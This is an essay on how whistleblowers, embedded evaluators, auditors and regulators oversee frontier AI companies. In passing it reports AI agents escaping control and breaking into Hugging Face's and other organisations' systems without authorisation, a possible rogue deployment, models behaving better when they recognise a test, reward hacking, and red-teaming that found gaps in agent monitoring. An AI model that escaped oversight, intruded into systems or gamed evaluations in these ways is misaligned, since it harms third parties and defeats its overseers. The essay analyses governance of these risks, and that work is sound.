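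California's SB 53, which the governor approved in September 2025, is one of the first laws to protect AI company employees who warn about dangers that may not involve breaking the law. It protects only "covered employees", whom Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, describes as people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This probably includes an engineer who tests models for dangerous abilities and warns that one could help someone make a biological weapon, but not a salesperson who saw the test results by chance, or an outside contractor. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing the group in this way.

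She must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. She doesn't have to show that anything illegal has happened. A weapon of this kind would easily meet the threshold.

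She can then report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate the problem. The company may not use a contract to stop her from reporting or punish her for it. If it does, she can sue and recover her lawyers' fees. A large developer must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. According to Greenberg Traurig (2025), another law firm, the developer must update the person who reported every month and give its officers and directors a summary of reports and responses every quarter. The summary could help directors who otherwise hear about problems only from executives, although the company still writes it.

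SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who goes to a journalist or to an evaluator such as METR. It also doesn't protect reports of dangers that are lawful and fall below its catastrophic threshold. For example, a model that helped criminals steal $200 million from pensioners might not count as a catastrophe under SB 53. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any role, but only when they report suspected violations of the law.

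The European Union protects more people. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers contractors, trainees, shareholders, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. Anyone with reasonable grounds to believe a company is breaking the act can use the company's own channel or go straight to the authorities. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. Whoever receives a report must normally acknowledge it within seven days and say within three months what they are doing about it. People can go public if nobody acts in time, or immediately if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger or that the authorities would punish them or suppress the report. If the company then dismisses them, it must prove it had another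 reason.

But the directive protects people who report breaches, including conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, and not people who warn of a danger that involves no breach. The AI Act partly fills this gap by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee can report a careless assessment as a breach. If the company carefully assesses a risk, reduces it somewhat and accepts the rest, an employee who finds the remaining risk intolerable may have nothing to report. It is also unclear how much the directive helps someone who works in San Francisco, as many employees of frontier developers do.

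US Senator Chuck Grassley's proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect workers nationwide who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues prefer this standard to California's because it doesn't require a catastrophe. The standard could still be hard to apply to a disputed risk. Federal law already uses the phrase for government employees, and courts have considered how likely the harm is, how soon it would come and how serious it would be. An engineer who sees a 2% chance of disaster sometime in the next ten years would have a strong case on seriousness, but not on likelihood or timing.

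### Lessons from corporate fraud

Employees have a good record of exposing another kind of corporate wrongdoing, fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and credited employees with exposing 17% of them. The media and industry regulators exposed 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the markets, 7%. Employees exposed more than any of these groups, though they still missed or kept quiet about most of the frauds.

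In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to come forward. People who expose fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers, which is especially relevant in health care because the government pays for so much of it. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards were rarely available.

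In both fraud and AI safety cases, the evidence is inside the company and outsiders may never see it. But a false set of accounts can more or less prove the fraud once a journalist has a copy, while two engineers can read the same test results and honestly disagree about whether a model has a 0.5% or a 2% chance of causing a disaster. A regulator who receives those results may also have no law to enforce and no way to recover money from which to pay the whistleblower.

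Some safety failures are much closer to fraud. A company might skip a test that its framework requires, hide a break-in by its agents or tell directors that lawyers had cleared a model when they hadn't. Employees can document these failures, and the fraud figures give some reason to hope that one of them will. When the dispute is about judgement, an employee's testimony can give outsiders better evidence, but they still have to decide whether the employee is right.

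### Leaving

An employee who resigns gives up unvested shares and access to new evidence. A single resignation seldom slows a company's work and has most of its effect through publicity. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, wrote in a post viewed 6.1 million times that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He and Ilya Sutskever had led a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power, and dissolved the team after the two men left. The Next Web reports that the company later broke up two more teams concerned with AI's long-term effects, one of them when its leader resigned.

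Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years researching how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July. In a post about his resignation, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and urged other researchers to "call for different conditions". The post drew more than 100 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, who responded with an estimate of the chance of human extinction, and two other Anthropic safety researchers publicly supported much of Coxon's account.

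Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that more senior people had given similar warnings and received less attention. He suggests that public anger about data centres had made people more receptive, and that repetition can make a claim seem more plausible. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence that he was right. It is also unclear what he changed at the companies. Altman called giving evaluators employee-like access "a great idea" within a week, but OpenAI was also under pressure from its models' break-ins.

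Resignations can also make a company less cautious. Suppose 20 of its 100 researchers are very worried, and 30% of them leave each year, compared with 10% of the others. After three years, about 7 worried researchers and 58 others remain, so the worried share has fallen from 20% to 11%. The company may then replace those who left with people who worry less.

But many worried people stay. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in response to Coxon that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said the companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. An employee who believes this has a reason not to resign or refuse work alone, since a rival might gain from it. That reason would be much weaker if staff at several companies made the same demand at once. "Pacing the Frontier" showed that employees can organise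 across companies, but its signatories did not threaten to stop work.

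## Outside evaluators and auditors

Employees who stay at a company can still tell outside evaluators what they know, if the company lets them. Evaluators have no shares to lose and can usually publish at least part of what they find. But they depend on the company for access, and Rosenbacke and colleagues know of no AI company that has said who outside the company can stop anything it does.

### Four kinds of assessment

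Outside assessors do several different jobs, and a good result on one of them may tell readers little about the others.

| Kind of assessment | Question | Example | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model test | What can this model do? | METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release | How the company uses and monitors the model |
| Review of a risk report | Does the company's argument hold up? | METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports | Evidence and dangers the company left out |
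| Compliance audit | Did the company follow the rules? | An audit against a safety framework | Dangers the rules don't cover |
| Standing supervision | Should the company be allowed to do this? | Bank examiners | Problems the supervisor has grown used to |

Model tests are the most familiar kind of outside review. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams used their own methods to test whether the model could plan laboratory work, attack computer systems or deceive its overseers, among other things.

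Testing a finished model misses dangers that arise before release. Apollo Research points out that it also reveals little about how well the company watches its agents. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. For the risk of models working against their developers, METR (2026) now thinks that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising than assessing one model on its release.

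Compliance audits are common in finance and cybersecurity, where auditors have had decades to agree on standards. The White House accord of September 2026 commits AI companies to using outside auditors or evaluators, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires. A company could hire a firm that helped design its safeguards, or agree on a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Customers might then mistake a favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but the accord does leave these terms undefined.

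### One assessment, step by step

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one assessment in unusual detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed in November 2026 to spend six weeks inside OpenAI, starting in early December. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce, but it provides computing power, devices and desks.

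The team will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of its success. It will see several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their step-by-step reasoning. It will also see selected internal tests, many records of past training and evaluation runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. The team can ask for more, and OpenAI will decide whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

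Transluce controls the text of its report. OpenAI sees it first and can request the removal of trade secrets and other unpublished information. Transluce can't publish any results about the internal-only models. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which can halt a release. The committee also receives the complete report.

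An outsider's full findings will therefore reach people with the authority to order a stop. This is the most valuable part of the arrangement, because the committee otherwise gets most of its information from the company. But if the committee reads the report and does nothing, the public may never learn that there was anything to act on. Results about the internal-only models will stay secret, even though some of the most serious risks arise during internal use.

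Apollo Research's contract with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, has different limits. OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that her team skipped a test, but Apollo can't find this in the records and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can tell readers only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from unverified claims that might be wrong, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

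Another of OpenAI's assessors, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders less to judge the company by.

### METR's work with the companies

METR has done more of this work in public than most evaluators. In October 2025, it published a review of a report in which Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, which means deliberately undermining people's work or oversight. METR read the unredacted report, questioned employees in writing and in interviews, and agreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

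METR's questions also helped Anthropic notice a misunderstanding among its staff about whether its training methods might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. METR knew far less about the models than Anthropic did, but it asked something that Anthropic's staff had not. METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's claims on trust, and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

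METR published four more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. Its review of one section of the February report came out on 8 May, and its reviews of two sections of the August report followed on 20 October and 5 November. METR may have told Anthropic what it thought much sooner. But Anthropic issues these reports every three to six months, so the public may not get an outside opinion on one report until the next is almost due.

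Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that companies publish two figures for each new generation of model: how long it took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They worry about "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on the next model before anyone has dealt with the open questions about the last one, but they don't think checking has to be faster than building. They want each company to specify in advance which checks it must finish before going further.

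A late review can still affect the public debate. METR's November review was about Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the review made people in the field worry about how close companies are to AI that builds better AI by itself, and some of them called for new regulation.

In METR's most ambitious project, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access in February and March 2026 to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR didn't think the agents could make such a deployment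 very hard to stop, but expected this to change substantially within months. By July, OpenAI had discovered that its agents had broken into another company's systems. METR's warning was timely, but METR had no power to make anyone act on it.

None of the four companies could veto METR's report, and METR considered this a clear improvement on earlier agreements. But each company decided which of its unpublished information METR could include, and METR said that information had been removed only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. Companies could also withdraw at any point before approving the use of their information, and METR would not tell anyone, so readers can't know whether another company took part and withdrew.

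METR acknowledged making compromises to stay on good terms with the companies. It contested relatively few removals, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main conclusions. Leaving out weak claims may be good practice, but METR says its need for good relations influenced such decisions. This is a mild form of the pressure that leads to capture, and readers know about it only because METR disclosed it.

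METR has also tested how well companies monitor their own agents. In March 2026, it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks on Anthropic's systems and found several new weaknesses. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a similar exercise that began at OpenAI in July. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, spent three weeks with access to OpenAI's code and internal documents and interviewed about a dozen staff. They found gaps in the monitoring and gave OpenAI a 61-page report.

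OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it uses, but METR had not checked this, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) says the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI was already changing the system during the exercise, so it may have made some of these improvements anyway. Still, two outsiders with good access found problems in three weeks that the company's own staff had missed. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on another assessment of the monitoring, which could show whether the fixes work.

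Evaluators have had less time to investigate accidents. METR's inquiry into the break-in by OpenAI's agents began with two days on the company's premises, and OpenAI invited METR back twice because the first data were too limited. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic was looking for its own failures, so there was good reason for an outsider to check the search. METR's current agreement with Anthropic allows METR to publish its own assessments of such incidents.

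### Promises of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to Anthropic. Sam Altman promised something similar for OpenAI, but the two companies have carried out their promises quite differently.

According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), METR's six-member team at Anthropic has company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove customers' data, legally privileged material, details of how its models are built and other information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can publicly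 say whether it thinks a removal was justified.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Few employees are likely to try, since two of the safety researchers OpenAI fired in October say the company objected to their contact with outside organisations.

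OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. A cautious first phase would be reasonable if later phases go further. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described a plan for six people to spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether anyone could detect it. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might not be able to reach a definitive conclusion. If it can't,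 the absence of bad findings would not be a sign that OpenAI's models are safe.

Apollo could complain because it had negotiated the right to publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. That right is useful even when access is poor, because if a company refuses to show evaluators its agents' logs, the evaluators can report the refusal, and customers and regulators can ask why.

### What bank supervisors have

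Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome the plan but think the comparison leaves out what makes bank supervision work. The state or an industry levy funds the supervisor, so a bank can't cut off the money after a disagreement. The supervisor can also escalate from a question to a warning, then to an order, and finally to direct action such as freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

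Bank supervisors use their mildest enforcement steps far more than their harshest. A warning works because the bank knows an order could follow. An AI company warned by METR knows that METR could embarrass it by publishing the concerns, but the company can carry on.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies pay into a common fund managed by an independent body. The fund would support a team inside each company, and the team would take its concerns to a named senior person, then the board, then the independent body, with a deadline at each step. Someone who doesn't report to the chief executive could stop any action on a short, published list, such as starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability, or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment.

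Rosenbacke and colleagues think companies could begin by signing a contract, and there is a precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, an association of New York banks examined members when rumours spread and suspended or expelled those that failed. But Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a company could withdraw when facing a costly stop, which is when the contract matters most, so they want legislation to follow. Three of them work on tools for the kind of decision review the group recommends, which gives them a stake in the idea.

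Supervisors with strong powers can fail too. Switzerland's financial regulator had concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The power to cancel a launch could also make an evaluator's job harder, because engineers may speak less freely to someone who has it than to someone who only writes reports. A company could reduce this problem by having one group investigate and another decide, as Transluce and OpenAI's committee might do.

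### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best controlled evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many heavily polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report them to its pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an honest auditor risked losing the work to a more lenient one.

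Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment on this system, which they reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the reformed system, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other teams remeasured emissions at some plants to check the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

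Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Of every 100 plants, 93 passed, and even if all seven failures were correct, 52 of those 93 were over the limit. A pass was almost worthless as evidence of compliance, because it lowered the chance that a plant was over the limit only from 59% to 56%.

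The reforms made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard. If 80% of those 52 false passes disappeared, about ten of the roughly 51 remaining passes would be false, so a plant that passed would have about a one in five chance of being over the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors.

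The plants' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters. Gujarat's regulator could close such plants or cut off their electricity and water, so an honest report could lead to a serious penalty.

Outside evaluators of AI companies also need the companies to invite them back, so this part of the Gujarat evidence probably applies to them. METR's account of its own compromises suggests that even an evaluator that wants to be honest can feel this pressure. But nobody has shown that AI evaluators falsify results as Gujarat's auditors did, so better incentives might improve their reports much less than they improved the Gujarat audits.

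The main difference between auditing pollution and evaluating AI models is in measurement. A second pollution auditor could measure emissions from the same chimney and compare them with a legal limit. When honest evaluators disagree about whether a model's safeguards are good enough, a second opinion may not show who is right. Nor can anyone reward an evaluator for accurately estimating a 1% chance of catastrophe, because the outcome of one release would provide almost no evidence about whether the estimate was right.

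Some parts of an AI assessment can be checked much as a smoke measurement can. A second team could repeat a test to see whether it gets the same results, or check the same procedures an internal auditor would. Regulators could also score evaluators' short-term forecasts. Companies or regulators could apply the checks and rewards used for pollution auditors in Gujarat to these parts and leave the rest to judgement.

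Random assignment would also be harder. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, but there are only a few frontier companies, and evaluators may need months to understand one company's systems. A new evaluator every year would be less dependent on the company but also less informed. Duflo and colleagues changed assignment, pay and checking together, so their results don't show how much each change contributed. A company that changed only who pays might get much less of the benefit.

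### Who appoints, pays, dismisses and edits

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who can dismiss a supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. They also cite NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software that astronauts' lives depend on. It makes sense to ask who appoints AI evaluators, who pays them, who can dismiss them and who can edit their reports.

Companies still appoint most of their evaluators themselves. OpenAI selected its four assessors and can reject individual members of Transluce's team. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals from June 2026, would require every frontier developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's evaluations and risk reports. No developer could then go without a review, but unless the standards for evaluators were strict, it could still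 choose the one it expected to be most lenient.

Outside evaluators are paid in different ways. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the company and Accenture, a large consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic would pay Accenture, although Anthropic thought pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has a further reason to want them to trust the technology.

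Refusing payment from a company helps, but evaluators still depend on the company for access to its unreleased models. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI and still has this problem, as does METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Donations can replace a lost fee but not lost access, so ending access has much the same effect as dismissing the evaluator. A contract lasting several years could protect evaluators if the company could end it only for reasons such as a security breach, and never because of a finding.

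Companies have given up more control over editing. METR once had to submit some reports for companies' approval. Anthropic has now given up any veto over METR's reports, and OpenAI can't remove Apollo's findings merely because it dislikes them. A company can still remove the evidence for a finding, which may leave readers with a conclusion they can't check. Anthropic lets the evaluator criticise such removals, which makes them less tempting.

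An evaluator can meet all these conditions and still want a job at the company. The people best able to assess frontier models have often worked at a frontier company or may later work at one. OpenAI's rules for its assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Rosenbacke and colleagues also recommend a cooling-off period, but they don't expect any rule to make evaluators completely independent.

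### The companies' reasons for limits

Companies have good reasons not to show evaluators everything. A stolen copy of a model could be extremely dangerous, and every extra person with access gives thieves another target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Outside testing can also create risks directly. Anthropic's models reached the internet from a third party's test environment and then broke into real organisations' systems.

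Protecting trade secrets is a more awkward reason to withhold information, because it serves the company's profits as well as the public. Anthropic says some information about its computing power and training is commercially sensitive, and a competitor could use it. But evaluators may need some of the same information. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025, the company told it how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into each successive model. Anthropic had argued that the new models were safe partly because they were similar to older ones, and the public couldn't check that argument without the figures.

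Too few people can do this work well, and the companies often turn to the same ones. METR is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can compare them, but a mistake in its methods could affect its judgement of both. Training more evaluators will take years, and the companies are paying for some of the training. Desai argues that assessments need both people who understand how models behave and professional auditors who know how to examine a company's controls, and that neither group can automatically do the other's job.

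These reasons justify some limits better than others. Security is a strong reason to require evaluators to work on site and on company devices, and to keep weapons-related results out of public reports. It is a weaker reason to restrict whom evaluators may talk to once they have passed the company's checks. A shortage of qualified people may explain why a company starts with a small team, but not why it would refuse that team's requests for more access.

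## Governments: regulators, attorneys general and military buyers

If an AI company refuses to show an evaluator its records, the evaluator can complain in public, but a government can order the company to hand them over and punish it for lying. A government can also fine the company, block a release, and impose the same rule on every company.

Companies often argue that if they paused, their rivals would carry on. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause partly for this reason. A law removes that excuse by binding all the companies it covers, but some developers will be outside its reach. California can regulate companies that do business there, but it can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model's weights for anyone to download.

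### The laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to those that also earn more than $500 million a year. According to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, they must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state an assessment every three months of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and they may not lie about any of this.

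According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 53 set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Because the law doesn't specify how safe a model must be, a company with a weak framework can comply by publishing and following it.

The fines are small, at most $1 million per violation according to the law firm O'Melveny. In August 2026, Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of about $65 billion a year, or $1 million about every eight minutes. The embarrassment of a public lawsuit probably deters companies more than the fine.

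*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may mean they act too late. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence they need for better rules. The report concedes that California still has to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves show how few people have the expertise that both companies and regulators need, though they don't discredit the report.

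SB 53's first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The state said the incident didn't meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or sooner if people are in imminent danger. But a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

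Regulators should want to hear about near misses, because they reveal weaknesses before anyone dies. OpenAI now seems to support a stricter law. In August, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that his order revived parts of SB 1047, the stricter bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

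New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee those developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the removal of that ban before the final version became law.

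Illinois has passed a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three, argues that mandatory disclosure is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing today's tests into a statute, but a weaker one against letting a regulator stop a release when the company's own tests show serious danger.

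Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must send the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each covered model, and must usually bring in outside evaluators. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

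A break-in like the one at Hugging Face seems more likely to count as a reportable incident under this code than under SB 53. But the act mainly covers models on the European market, and OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* also criticises the act and its code for not specifying how much a company must reduce a risk, which leaves the company to decide how much risk is acceptable.

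Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $65 billion, the maximum would be almost $2 billion.

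| Law | Status in December 2026 | Maximum fine | Can the regulator stop a release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, on the European market |

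The Commission has had these powers for only a few months, so it isn't clear how willing it will be to use them against an American company.

Just Security argued that no government could have stopped Anthropic if it had chosen to release its Mythos model widely. Yet Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI,'*, reports that the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to another Anthropic model, Fable 5, in June 2026. Washington can evidently limit access to a model even without a law on frontier AI.

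### California sues OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September 2026, which he could do without SB 53. At the end of the month he served the company with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. The *New York Times* had just reported on internal emails in which, months before the break-in, OpenAI executives pushed for faster testing. An attorney general can subpoena such emails without waiting for someone to show them to a journalist, and can also subpoena documents that evaluators see only with the company's permission.

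Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had deliberately left out safeguards while training and experimenting with its models. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that the agents had escaped and, by its own account, found out only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

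The suit relies on two much older kinds of law. California's unfair competition law forbids deceptive business practices, and Bonta says OpenAI misled the public about its safety. Public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that endangers the community. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has been open about the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

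If Bonta wins, a court could change how OpenAI tests models long before their release, a power SB 53 gives no regulator. But such a case can take years, and OpenAI will train several new models in the meantime. The judge would also be setting safety rules for one company under laws that weren't written for AI. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some merit, because its competitors could keep using practices that the court had forbidden OpenAI to use.

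Bonta is an elected politician, so he has a reason to take up cases that worry voters. That makes him less dependent on AI companies than an evaluator is, but it may lead him to pursue visible accidents rather than more dangerous practices that haven't yet hurt anyone.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, have additional power over OpenAI because a charity controls it and state attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. In September 2025, after the deaths of young people who had used chatbots, the two wrote to OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely. MLex quotes their promise that this would be "required and enforced by our respective offices".

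The two attorneys general had leverage because either could have gone to court to stop OpenAI's planned reorganisation. In October 2025, they agreed not to object, on conditions that preserved the OpenAI Foundation's control over the board and its safety committee's power to halt a release. The committee's chair can observe meetings of the company's board but cannot be a member. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

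The strictest condition requires directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, without balancing it against shareholders' financial interests as they otherwise would.

If OpenAI breaks these terms, the attorneys general can sue to enforce them. They can also use their ordinary powers over charities, which include asking a court to remove directors who betray the charity's purpose. This partly makes up for the fact that the public cannot sue the directors.

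Proving that a director broke the rule about the mission would be difficult, though. Suppose the directors approve a risky launch because OpenAI needs the revenue. They can say that the revenue pays for safety research and keeps a careful company at the frontier, so the launch serves the mission. An attorney general would probably need emails or testimony showing that the directors were really thinking about the share price.

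Bonta's November complaint names both the Foundation and the company as defendants. But the laws it cites on its first page are unfair competition and nuisance laws, which he could have used against any AI company.

### A voluntary accord and its deadlines

At the federal level, President Trump prefers to let the companies regulate themselves. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House. They promised to monitor what their models can do and to give the responsible staff enough authority to keep the models from hacking into other systems. They also promised outside assessments and reviews by an independent committee of the board. Trump called these promises "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

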